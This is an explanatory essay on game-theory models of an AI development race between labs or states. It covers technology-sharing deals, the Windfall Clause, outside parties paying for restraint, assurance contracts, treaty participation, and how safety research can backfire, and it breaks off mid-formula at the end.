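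The table gives the payoffs that follow from these numbers. The gap is the number of discoveries by which the leader is ahead.

| Gap | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader's immediate gain from not sharing | Leader's later loss from the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 11.7 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 8.6 | 8.1 |

At a gap of 1, the laggard would win a race about 35% of the time, so it breaks the deal rather than give up that chance. At a gap of 3 or more, the laggard is so unlikely to catch up that the leader would rather keep its discoveries and race. Both states keep the deal only at a gap of 2, a pattern Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

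In other cases, a race never happens if the gap is large enough, which they call the Hopeless Laggard effect. Whether this happens depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are. With the other numbers unchanged, a laggard that is far behind gives up without any deal if a discovery is worth less than about 0.33 per period, because its research no longer pays for itself. Between 0.33 and 0.5, the laggard would race if it got nothing, but the leader is willing to share at any distance to avoid the laggard's accidents. Above 0.5, a leader that is far ahead prefers to keep its discoveries, so a deal is possible only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat, and if discoveries are valuable enough, no deal is possible at any distance.

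Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. If the penalty for losing were 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would fear a race too little to ever share. If the penalty were 10, the deal would work at gaps of 3 and 4 but no longer at 2. The leader would worry more about a distant laggard, and the laggard would have to be further behind before it gave up hope of winning.

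Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very strong rewards for winning make firms more inclined to keep a breakthrough secret than to disclose it. In Stafford and Trager's model, by contrast, the leader discloses in return for its rival's restraint, which is worth more when the stakes are higher.

The deal hardly slows the leader down. In the numerical case with a gap of 2, transformative AI takes 25 periods on average under the deal and 23.5 in a race. The main benefit is that the laggard stops its research, which cuts the number of accidents almost in half. But the model includes no danger from transformative AI itself. If the main danger is that the winner's AI escapes control, the deal helps only if the leader takes more care when it has no active rival.

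### Why instalments stop

Stafford and Trager also consider a leader that pays money in instalments for as long as the laggard does no research. The leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap widens. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it wouldn't race even without the money, and the leader stops paying.

The laggard can foresee this, so when one more discovery would end the payments, it does better to start racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects that and stops paying one discovery earlier. By backward induction, this reasoning can rule out even the first payment.

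Paying a laggard to stay out can work if discoveries are rare, because the laggard can expect many payments before the gap becomes too wide. In some cases, paying works and sharing technology doesn't. Sharing technology has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. AI is advancing quickly, but a laggard that expects transformative AI within a few years would have little time to benefit from what the leader gave it.

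### Sharing without inspectors

In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret while accepting the leader's technology. Using a secret discovery would reveal it, and an accident would expose the research. If transformative AI is far off, or accidents are likely or damaging, secret research isn't worthwhile for the laggard, so the deal can hold even though the leader can't inspect the laggard.

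In another extension, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. If the leader discovers nothing for long enough, it runs out of things to share. The laggard can't tell this from cheating, so bad luck can end the deal.

The states must also agree on what counts as a discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. An AI developer, for example, might share last year's models and the methods used to train them.

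Sharing has other effects when the recipient stays in the race. *Share to Scare* (Jansen, 2026) studies firms that share technology without getting a promise in return. Sharing shows a rival that the firm is a stronger competitor than the rival expected, but the rival can copy the technology and become stronger too. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that would help AI labs share intellectual property. Because sharing would speed up progress, the broker would charge a fee to cover the added risk of catastrophe. Stafford and Trager's deal avoids this problem by requiring the laggard to stop its own research.

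### The nuclear precedent

The title of *The IAEA Solution* refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries run them safely. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could increase vastly within a decade. About 40 countries are now able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager credit this partly to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get access to civilian nuclear technology.

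The negotiations resemble the model in some ways. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of weapons technology. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to the double standard and wanted something in return. US intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of these countries could build a bomb within a decade. The final treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses. In Stafford and Trager's reading, the superpowers made this offer because some laggards were close to a bomb, and most countries accepted it because they were still far enough from having one.

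Other scholars doubt that the treaty was such a bargain. Dane Swango argued in 2014 that the United States had not committed to helping members and also shared nuclear technology with countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still essential for persuading other countries to accept the treaty. The superpowers also offered some countries military protection in exchange for joining.

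A more serious objection is that civilian aid may have helped countries build weapons. Stafford and Trager cite three studies, by Matthew Kroenig, Matthew Fuhrmann, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, as evidence that countries receiving such aid were more likely to pursue and eventually acquire nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann also found that countries that had joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Neither finding settles what the bargain achieved, because a country that wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian help, and one that doesn't gives up little by signing.

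Aid may work better as an inducement when suppliers refuse it to countries that stay out of an agreement. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major nuclear suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of nuclear aid then persuaded some countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, concedes that the non-proliferation system failed to stop several countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have". He criticizes Iran, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, for boasting that it had everything it needed for a bomb while insisting that it didn't intend to build one. Iran's stocks included uranium enriched almost to weapons grade. A country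 can therefore use technology it acquired for peaceful purposes to get very close to a weapon.

Safe AI technology would be even harder to separate from dangerous AI technology. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and a country that builds a power station has not built part of a bomb. In Stafford and Trager's model, however, every discovery that the leader shares is a step towards transformative AI. The laggard stays the same distance behind the leader but gets closer to transformative AI, so it becomes more dangerous if the deal collapses.

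### Promising to share the winnings

Developers could also agree in advance to share what the winner gains. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate a large part of any profits so extreme that only an economically transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. Under its provisional schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output. It would owe 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

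In one example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion of it, or about 10%, under its promise. If the company had a 1% chance of ever earning that much, and would then owe the same amount every year, the promise would cost an expected $650 million or so at signing, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* asks whether the clause would also make developers more careful. It extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be more careful if its rivals don't mind losing so much. Donating part of the winnings to causes that every firm values narrows the gap between winning and losing. It reduces enmity from e to

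e × (1 − t) / (1 − td)

where t is the share of the winnings that firms pledge and d is how much they dislike the donation. At d = 0, a donation is as good for a firm as winning and keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity e is 0.5, d is 0.2 and the leader is ahead by 0.25. Without a clause, the leader's safety level is 0.5, so half of such races end in disaster. If firms pledge half the winnings, enmity falls to about 0.28 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.9.

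The paper's main case has two firms, each with a capability between 0 and 2, and each knows the other's capability during the race. The average chance of disaster is 23% without a clause and zero if the firms pledge all their winnings. With d at 0.2, it is 13% if they pledge half and 21% if they pledge only 10%, which is roughly what the company in O'Keefe and colleagues' example would owe. A pledge large enough to help charities could therefore do little to slow a race.

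The clause is a form of conditional pledge because it takes effect only if every competitor signs. Before they know who is ahead, two firms would both sign a full pledge if d were below about 0.42. Five firms would sign even if d were as high as 0.67, because the race between them is so dangerous. At that level, they would be giving the money to causes they liked less than a rival's victory, in exchange for a much better chance of avoiding disaster.

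### Would rivals believe the promise?

The paper argues that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. But its formulas imply that when d is 0.2, a leader would prefer no clause to a full pledge if its lead were above 0.4, which happens 64% of the time in the two-firm case. Withdrawal wouldn't threaten safety much, because a leader that far ahead can be careful without losing the race. If leaders withdrew whenever they wanted to but otherwise kept the full pledge, the chance of disaster would still be below 1%.

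The promise is much weaker after the race, because the winner would rather keep its money and its rivals can no longer punish it by racing. If they foresee this, they will ignore the promise and compete as hard as before. The instalments failed for a similar reason, because the leader stopped paying once the laggard was no longer a threat.

A contract would therefore have to replace the threat. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, Leike, an AI safety researcher, argues that this would be incredibly hard. A company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion in one year on lawyers to escape the clause. Even if its drafters had $10 million, the company could outspend them a million to one. Leike doubts that any legal system has faced such an unequal contest. A commenter replied that extra spending on lawyers eventually makes little difference, because the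 outcome also depends on the judge and the evidence.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, suggests that a company might not need to spend so much. Courts award nothing for losses they consider "remote speculation", and a sceptical judge might see a future share of world output that way. A company that owed $488 billion and had an even chance of paying nothing would save $244 billion on average, minus legal fees, by breaking its promise. Before the windfall, it could also sell its technology to a buyer that had never signed the clause.

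The analysis recommends that companies consider promising shares instead of cash. Courts usually award damages for a broken promise to pay money, but they are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique, such as a special class of shares.

Investors can also undo a promise to share a windfall before there is one. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. According to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*, half of a $40 billion investment by SoftBank depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that OpenAI removed the cap.

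The public kept part of its claim through the non-profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected to an earlier plan to eliminate the non-profit, and it remains in control. It also received shares worth about $130 billion, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), so it will still benefit from a windfall, but it will no longer get everything above a limit.

Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). If both firms in the two-firm model pledged 5% of their winnings, the chance of disaster would fall only from 23% to 22%. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to donate 80% of their wealth (Fortune, 2026). That reduces their personal gain from winning, but most of the company's winnings would still go to other shareholders.

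Who decides how to spend the money also matters. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises the concern that a chief executive might race harder for the chance to control a huge charitable fund. One reply points out that the original proposals would give the money to a trust outside the company's control. Such a trust could also reassure rivals, who might otherwise expect the winner to spend the money on causes they opposed.

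A government could take part of the prize before anyone wins it. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund. Because the fund would own its shares before the profits arrived, it wouldn't have to rely on the winner's promise to share them. But a US tax would probably not reach Chinese developers, so it would do little to reduce the prize in a race between the two countries.

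## Can an outside party select the outcome it wants?

A leader that promises to pay its rival has a reason to stop paying once it has won. A party outside the race, such as a government or a foundation, may be easier to believe. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, ask how much such a party would have to spend to get the outcome it wants. Their outsider can only promise the players money, depending on what everyone does, and it keeps its promises. It can't change the rules, forbid any choice or fine anyone.

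They also assume little about how the players reason, only that a player avoids any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The outsider therefore looks for promises that make the action it wants from each player dominant. An outcome has a "k-implementation" if such promises exist and the outsider ends up paying no more than k in total.

In their opening example, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service. A user alone on a service gets 6 if it is the fast one and 4 if it is the slow one. If they share a service, its speed halves, so each gets 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The outsider wants them to choose different services. It promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast service, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast service is now best for user 1, and the slow one for user 2, whatever the other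 user does. They therefore choose different services, and the outsider pays nothing because neither condition for payment is met.

### Insurance for the developer that holds back

The same method works in the running example at a 15% risk of catastrophe, where the developers are in a stag hunt. Suppose the outsider promises 86 to any developer that holds back while its rival races. These are A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed:

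| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −220 + 86 = −134 |
| A races | −50 | −135 |

The outsider's promise makes holding back the best choice for both A and B, whatever the other does, so both hold back and the outsider pays nothing. Without the promise, A would hold back only if it was at least 63% sure that B would too, whereas now it only has to trust the outsider.

After a catastrophe there might be nobody left to pay, so a realistic promise would cover only a safe win by the rival. This happens 85% of the time, so the payment must be more than 100 to be worth more than 85 on average. The threshold would be 100 at any level of risk, because when a race ends safely, A gets 0 on average if it joins and −100 if it stays out.

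At a 5% risk, the outsider must offer more than insurance. A developer whose rival holds back gets 50 by racing and 0 by holding back, so the outsider must promise 50 to each developer if both hold back. It has to pay this, because both holding back is the outcome it wants. It must also promise at least 95 to a developer that holds back alone, but it never pays that part.

### The price of an outcome

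Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that this pattern holds in any finite game where each player has at least two choices. The lowest price of an outcome is the sum of each player's largest possible gain from changing only its own choice.

Suppose a player could gain 50 by doing something else while everyone else does what the outsider wants. The outsider must pay that player at least 50 to comply, so its total payment can't be less than the sum of these gains across all players. It doesn't need to pay more. To make the chosen action dominant, it must also make that action attractive when other players don't comply, and it can promise whatever payments this requires. If the promises work, everyone complies, so those extra payments never fall due.

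These gains sum to zero only at a Nash equilibrium, so an outsider can implement an outcome at no final cost if and only if that outcome is already an equilibrium. To implement any other outcome, the outsider must pay to create a new equilibrium. The table applies the formula to the running example.

| Chance of catastrophe | Promise to a developer that holds back alone | Actual payment to each if both hold back | Total cost |
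|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 80 | 160 |
| 5% | 95 | 50 | 100 |
| 8% | 92 | 20 | 40 |
| 15% | just over 85 | 0 | 0 |

Buying restraint costs the most when the technology is least dangerous. At a 5% risk, an outsider that cared only about preventing the catastrophe would be willing to spend 100 if it stood to lose more than 2,000 from the catastrophe. That is about twice what one of the developers would lose, measured from 0, so a government that counted the harm to its whole population might well pay.

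The theorem applies to good and bad equilibria alike. At a 15% risk, both developers racing is also an equilibrium, so an outsider that wanted a race could bring one about at no cost. An investor could promise 51 to any developer that raced alone. Against a rival that held back, racing would then be worth 1, compared with 0 for holding back. Racing is already the better reply to a rival that races. Both developers would therefore race, and the investor would pay nothing because neither raced alone. This promise is also smaller than the 86 that the advocate of restraint had to offer.

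In the game of chicken described earlier, the outsider could choose which developer goes ahead. It would promise at least 40 to the chosen developer if both raced, and at least 50 to the other if both held back. Again it would pay neither. This would prevent both from racing and getting −180, but the other developer would still get −140.

### Paying one developer and not the other

At a 15% risk, the outsider can get both developers to hold back by insuring only A. A then holds back whatever B does. B can work this out and would rather have 0 than −50, so it holds back without any promise.

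Paying only A saves money if the outsider can't make its payments depend on what the rival does. Suppose it can offer only a fixed subsidy for holding back. It must pay A just over 85, since A might otherwise expect B to race, but it doesn't have to pay B. If it had to make the same offer to both, both racing would remain an equilibrium at any subsidy below 85, and removing that equilibrium would cost slightly more than 170.

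Economists call this approach "divide and conquer". Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies a party that makes separate deals with several agents, each of which affects the others. He asks what happens if the party isn't allowed to choose the equilibrium, or isn't allowed to offer the agents different contracts. The answer depends on whether an agent becomes more or less eager to trade as others trade more. Developers in a stag hunt become more eager to hold back as others hold back, so persuading one makes the next easier to persuade.

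In *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003), Eyal Winter found a similar result for workers on a joint project. An employer wants the only equilibrium to be one in which every worker makes an effort. If each worker's effort adds more to the project when more of the others work, the cheapest set of bonuses that achieves this is unequal, even if the workers are identical. One worker is paid enough to work even if the others shirk, and another is paid less because they can count on their colleagues to work.

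Winter also shows that nearly identical people can receive very different amounts, and the same happens with the fixed subsidy. Suppose A would win a mutual race 51% of the time and B 49%. A would need about 87 to hold back against a racing rival, and B about 83. The outsider would pay B 83 and A nothing. If A's chance of winning were 70%, the outsider could secure B's restraint for 51. Starting with the laggard is therefore cheaper, even though the leader is more likely to build the dangerous system. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* generalizes the method to a large class of games. The outsider ranks the agents and makes offers that they accept in that order.

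The outsider can pay even less if the developers choose in turn. At a 5% risk, restraint costs 100 if they choose at the same time. If A goes first instead, the outsider can promise B slightly more than 50 for holding back after A has done so. B will then copy A, as it would under the contract described earlier, so A holds back without being paid and the total cost falls by about half. In lecture slides also called *Incentives and Discrimination*, Winter (2024) reports the same effect for workers who move in sequence.

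Unequal offers are stable in the sense that neither developer gains by changing its choice once it knows what the other has been promised. Before the offers are known, each would like to be the one that gets the money. At a 5% risk, both would want to move second, and either might delay to do so. The outsider could draw lots for the paid position, which would give both the same chance of being paid, though the result would still be unequal. A government that paid one company for doing what its competitor did for free would still have to defend this to the competitor's shareholders, and perhaps in court.

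The offers also have to be public. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when everyone can see them, but not when offers are private and an agent that receives a surprising offer doesn't change its mind about what the others were offered. In the example, B holds back without being paid only because it knows about A's insurance. If the outsider kept its contracts secret, it could tell each developer that the other was insured, so neither would have a reason to believe it.

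### Developers that learn by trial

These results assume that developers work out their best choice in advance. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) instead considers players that learn from repeated play. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by sticking to the best single strategy. The paper's only assumption about the players is that their average regret shrinks towards zero as they play more rounds, which many simple learning methods achieve.

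Without outside intervention, players in the paper's version of a stag hunt reach the good equilibrium only if they start close to it. Otherwise they drift towards the bad one, because each learns that cooperating with an uncooperative partner leaves it worse off than not cooperating.

An outsider, which the paper calls a mediator, can change this with two payments. The first, like the insurance, compensates a player that follows the plan when another player doesn't. With this payment alone, some of a player's choices can be tied, which gives a learner no reason to change its behaviour. The mediator therefore adds a small bonus for following the plan, whatever the others do. The bonus makes the planned action strictly better, so the players gradually adopt it and the mediator owes compensation less often.

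A larger bonus costs the mediator more, but players learn more slowly from a smaller one, so the mediator has to pay compensation for longer. With the best bonus size and a standard learning method, the average payment per round falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds. With sixteen times as many rounds, the average would halve and the total would be eight times as large.

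No fixed total budget is enough to guarantee the outcome a mediator wants. Zhang and colleagues prove this with players that return to the bad equilibrium whenever the current payments allow it. If the mediator offers enough to disturb that equilibrium, they take the money for that round and then go back. A fixed budget can pay for only a limited number of these rounds, which have a negligible effect on the players' average regret over a long enough game. A grant that ends on a set date could fail in the same way, with developers behaving well only until the money runs out.

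Steering is harder still when the mediator sees only what happened and not what players would have done in other circumstances. In one of the paper's examples, players choose in turn and the first uncooperative choice ends the round, so the mediator rarely gets to observe or reward a player who was willing to cooperate with an uncooperative group. In large enough groups, no fixed limit on the payment per round is high enough for steering to work. Steering does work if the limit can rise over time, but halving the average payment then takes about 256 times as many rounds. An outsider who saw only which models companies released, and not which ones they had been prepared to delay, would face a similar problem.

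The method suits decisions that developers make often and can survive getting wrong, such as how long to test each new model. It doesn't suit the choice in the running example, because at a 15% risk per race, the chance of catastrophe over ten rounds of learning by racing would be about 80%.

### A contract that needs every signature

Suppose the outsider, which so far has had only money, can also enforce an agreement. At a 5% risk, the two developers could sign a contract to hold back that takes effect only if both sign, with a penalty of more than 50 for breaking it. If B signs, A gets 0 by signing too and −45 by refusing. If B refuses, the contract is void and both race, so A gets −45 whether it signed or not. A therefore does at least as well by signing as by refusing. To secure this restraint, the outsider needs to spend only what it takes to make the penalty believable, instead of 100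 in payments.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a similar example in which a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the couple settle only once. The flexible lawyers sustain cooperation here, as the threat of a renewed race did in repeated games.

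Such commitments may not determine an outcome if each depends on the other player's action. Two players who each promise to match the other can keep their promises by both cooperating or both defecting. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, they cannot both keep their promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid both problems by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the other's action. For example, a developer would promise to hold back if its rival has signed the same document, and would otherwise remain free to act as it chooses.

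Their main theorem covers every game with two players and finitely many choices. With a rich enough set of voluntary commitments, any pair of average payoffs the players could achieve together can be an equilibrium, as long as neither player gets less than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. At a 5% risk, a developer can guarantee itself −45 by racing. Both developers holding back is therefore an equilibrium, but so is a contract under which A races alone with 32% probability and both hold back otherwise. A would get 16 on average and B about −45, which is barely enough for B to sign.

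The theorem therefore shows that a good contract can exist, but it doesn't show that developers will choose it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that players need a lot of coordination to pick the same contract from so many, and expect talking beforehand to help. An outsider could also help by drafting one fair contract and asking everyone to sign it. Companies can also use such commitments against the public. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that when every seller promises to match its competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy.

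### Paying people for a contract that fails

A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs can still fail. The economist Alexander Tabarrok gives the example of a town that can save itself from a flood by building a dike. The mayor announces that work will start only if everyone agrees to help. Everyone agreeing is an equilibrium. But if agreeing takes even a little effort, such as walking to the town hall, nobody agreeing is also an equilibrium, because a resident who expects even one neighbour to stay at home has no reason to go.

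Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, solves this by having the organizer pay the signatories if the contract fails. Suppose that if everyone signs, each person pays $80 for something worth $100 to them, and if anyone refuses, each person who signed receives $5. Signing then gains a person $20 if all the others sign and $5 if anyone refuses, so everyone signs and the organizer never pays the $5. The developers' contract could include a similar payment. Even a payment of 1 to a developer who signed when its rival refused would outweigh a small cost of signing.

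Tabarrok's result is weaker if the contract needs only some of the signatures. Then exactly the required number of people sign, and the rest benefit without paying. The result is also weaker if the organizer doesn't know how much people value the project. In one of his examples, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in a large group, and the organizer sets the terms that maximize its profit. The contract succeeds only half the time, even when the project costs nothing to produce, so the organizer often has to pay the people who signed.

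According to Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas found that these contracts increase the supply of public goods. A LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, expresses doubt that they can raise much money when organizers can't identify many people who value the project above some minimum. Frontier developers are few and easy to find, but it is hard to know how much they value restraint, and they have reasons to misstate this.

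### The developer outside the contract

A third developer, C, can defeat the purpose of a contract between A and B. Suppose the risk is still 5%, all three are equally capable, and the contract binds A and B to hold back regardless of what C does. C gets 50 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races, and A and B get −140 each. If A could leave the contract and race too, it would get −45, so everyone again has an incentive to race. A and B would have done better not to sign, since a race between all three is worth about −77 to each.

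A contract that takes effect only when all three have signed solves this. C can no longer race while the others hold back, because its refusal releases them. C gets 0 if it signs and −77 if it refuses, so it signs. This depends on A and B actually racing if C refuses, rather than holding back without it. In this example they would, because two-party restraint is worth less to them than a three-way race.

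Environmental treaties often lack this advantage. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, explains a model from Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In the model, countries decide whether to join a treaty to cut pollution. Members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while outsiders consider only themselves. Every cut benefits all countries equally. The table shows FAO's example with ten identical countries.

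| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | none |

When the treaty has three members, a fourth country's payoff would fall from 6,200 to 5,600 if it joined, so it stays out. Each of the three members would get 4,600 whether it stayed or left. The stable treaty therefore has three members and achieves only about 12% of the possible gain. If the world had only two countries, both would join.

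Suppose the treaty took effect only if all ten countries joined. Each would then be choosing between 20,000 with the treaty and 3,800 without it, and would sign. But if one refused, the other nine could still get 16,600 each by dropping the condition. A country that foresaw this would refuse and get 32,600. The condition works only if the nine can commit to abandoning a treaty they would still prefer to keep.

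An AI race may resemble either case. If the first superintelligence decides everything, restraint by some developers is worth little while another races, so they can credibly threaten to abandon their restraint. If every developer that slows down makes the world somewhat safer, as in Gan's model, developers may prefer to keep restraining themselves even if one refuses. Each developer would then have a reason to refuse, because the others would slow down anyway.

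Barrett sees a "huge qualitative difference" between a prisoner's dilemma with two players and one with three. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000), he argues that repeated play can't be relied on to sustain full cooperation among three or more countries if they can renegotiate after a breach, because they may prefer to forgive the cheater rather than carry out a punishment that also hurts them. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), he writes that three countries are too many for some problems, while even 200 is a small number for others. But he finds that cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve the most, because deterring cheating when the gains from it are large requires punishments that countries won't carry out.

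Almost all environmental treaties nevertheless take effect only after a minimum number of countries ratify them. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes these rules as a response to uncertainty about other states' willingness to cooperate. Under such a rule, a country can ratify early without the risk of acting alone. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), which tested such rules in experiments, notes that little was known about how well they worked.

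A treaty can also penalize countries that stay outside it. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, bans its members from trading in the controlled chemicals with non-members. Once enough countries had joined, the others did better to join too, so Barrett compares participation to a coordination game. The threat to restrict trade was credible because members wanted to keep production from moving to non-members, as it otherwise would have. When Russia threatened to break the rules, members made clear that they might restrict its trade, and Barrett writes that this worked.

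An AI agreement would need something that outsiders wanted and could get only from its members, such as advanced chips or access to large markets. Members would also have to be willing to lose sales to outsiders. Barrett criticizes the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for focusing on targets and timetables before working out how to enforce participation. AI negotiators would repeat that mistake if they began by arguing over how fast AI should be developed.

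### What the outsider needs

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the outsider knows every player's payoffs. Suppose the outsider thinks both developers put the risk at 15%, and promises 86 to a developer that holds back alone. If A actually puts the risk at 5%, A races whatever B does, because it expects 50 against a rival that holds back. B does put the risk at 15%, so it holds back, and the outsider pays it 86 even though A still races. Monderer and Tennenholtz find that, in general, an outsider can't count on implementing an outcome for free when players have private information.

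The outsider might also misjudge how much developers fear losing. If losing were as bad as catastrophe, at −900, the promise needed at a 15% risk would rise from just over 85 to just over 425. Since the outsider pays nothing if the promise works, it might be tempted to offer far more than it thought necessary. But in the original example, a one-sided race leaves the two developers 270 worse off in total, so if the promise were above 270, they could gain by arranging for one to race while the other held back and shared the compensation.

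The outsider must also be able to see what each developer does. An insurer that couldn't detect a secret training run wouldn't know whom to pay. Inspections would help, but a developer would discount the insurance by the chance that inspectors missed its rival's project. If inspectors detected only half of such projects in time, the promised payment would have to be twice as large.

Even if an outsider knows the payoffs and can see the choices, the developers must believe its promise to pay. If the promise works, the outsider never has to pay, so it can't build up a record of paying. It could deposit the money with a third party, as long as the developers trusted that party too. When the players are states, no higher authority can enforce such a promise. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models countries that promise to increase their own pollution cuts in proportion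 to others' cuts. It notes that if all the countries are free to break these promises, the promises are "cheap talk" and the countries are back in the original game. International custom requires states to keep the treaties they sign, and Barrett calls their record exemplary, but he adds that they may have signed only treaties that required what they would have done anyway.

Finally, the outsider needs enough money. If a payoff of 100 stood for $1 trillion, the outsider would have to be ready to give more than $1 trillion to a developer that held back and lost. No foundation has that much. A government could tax the winner to pay the loser, but only if it could make the winner pay. A state that feared domination by a rival might refuse any sum, especially if the rival could also dominate the outsider that promised to pay.

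Several governments could share the cost, but each would prefer the others to pay. Barrett describes this problem in the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries compensated poor ones for the cost of complying. The payments helped bring poor countries in, but the difficulty became getting rich countries to pay rather than getting them to cut their own emissions.

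## How can an attempt to slow the race backfire?

Suppose two developers think that building superintelligence carries a 12% risk of catastrophe. With the running example's payoffs, they are in a stag hunt, and because they trust each other, both hold back. Then a safety laboratory publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 8%. Each developer would now gain by racing alone, so both race. The chance of catastrophe rises from 0 to 8%, and each developer's payoff falls from 0 to −72.

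If the developers had already been racing, the same technique would have raised each one's payoff from −108 to −72. A safety improvement can therefore do harm if the danger was deterring developers from racing. Economists call it offsetting behaviour, or risk compensation, when people respond to a precaution by taking more risks and so lose some of its benefit.

### Safer technology, deployed sooner

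*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), studies this effect in a race between two states whose technical knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it safely.

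In one of their examples, the laggard is one step behind, deploying the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster, and losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. The table shows the results that follow from these numbers, assuming the states reach the safest available equilibrium.

| Risk of deploying the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
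| 22% | Both wait, and deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both deploy the most powerful version if the laggard catches up | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most powerful version they can | 17% |
| 6% | Both deploy the most powerful version they can | 6% |

The states change their behaviour when the risk crosses about 20%, and again at about 17%. Safety research that lowered the risk from 22% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more than four times as likely. Even lowering it to 6% would leave the states slightly worse off than they were at 22%. But once they are deploying their most powerful versions anyway, every further improvement in safety helps.

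A safety improvement is also more likely to make a race safer if the states are hostile enough to consider losing 60% as bad as a disaster, because they are then willing to deploy more dangerous versions. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the results can reduce the danger substantially, or make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead, but they warn against concluding that safety research is generally harmful.

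Today's AI companies are already racing, so the favourable case is more relevant to them. In Gan's model of three racing labs, requiring each lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%.

### Dearer chips and cheaper chips

A government could slow development by taxing computing power or restricting the supply of chips. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A higher price slows progress but also makes safety work more expensive.

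They find that for identical companies, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if

θ > α/β

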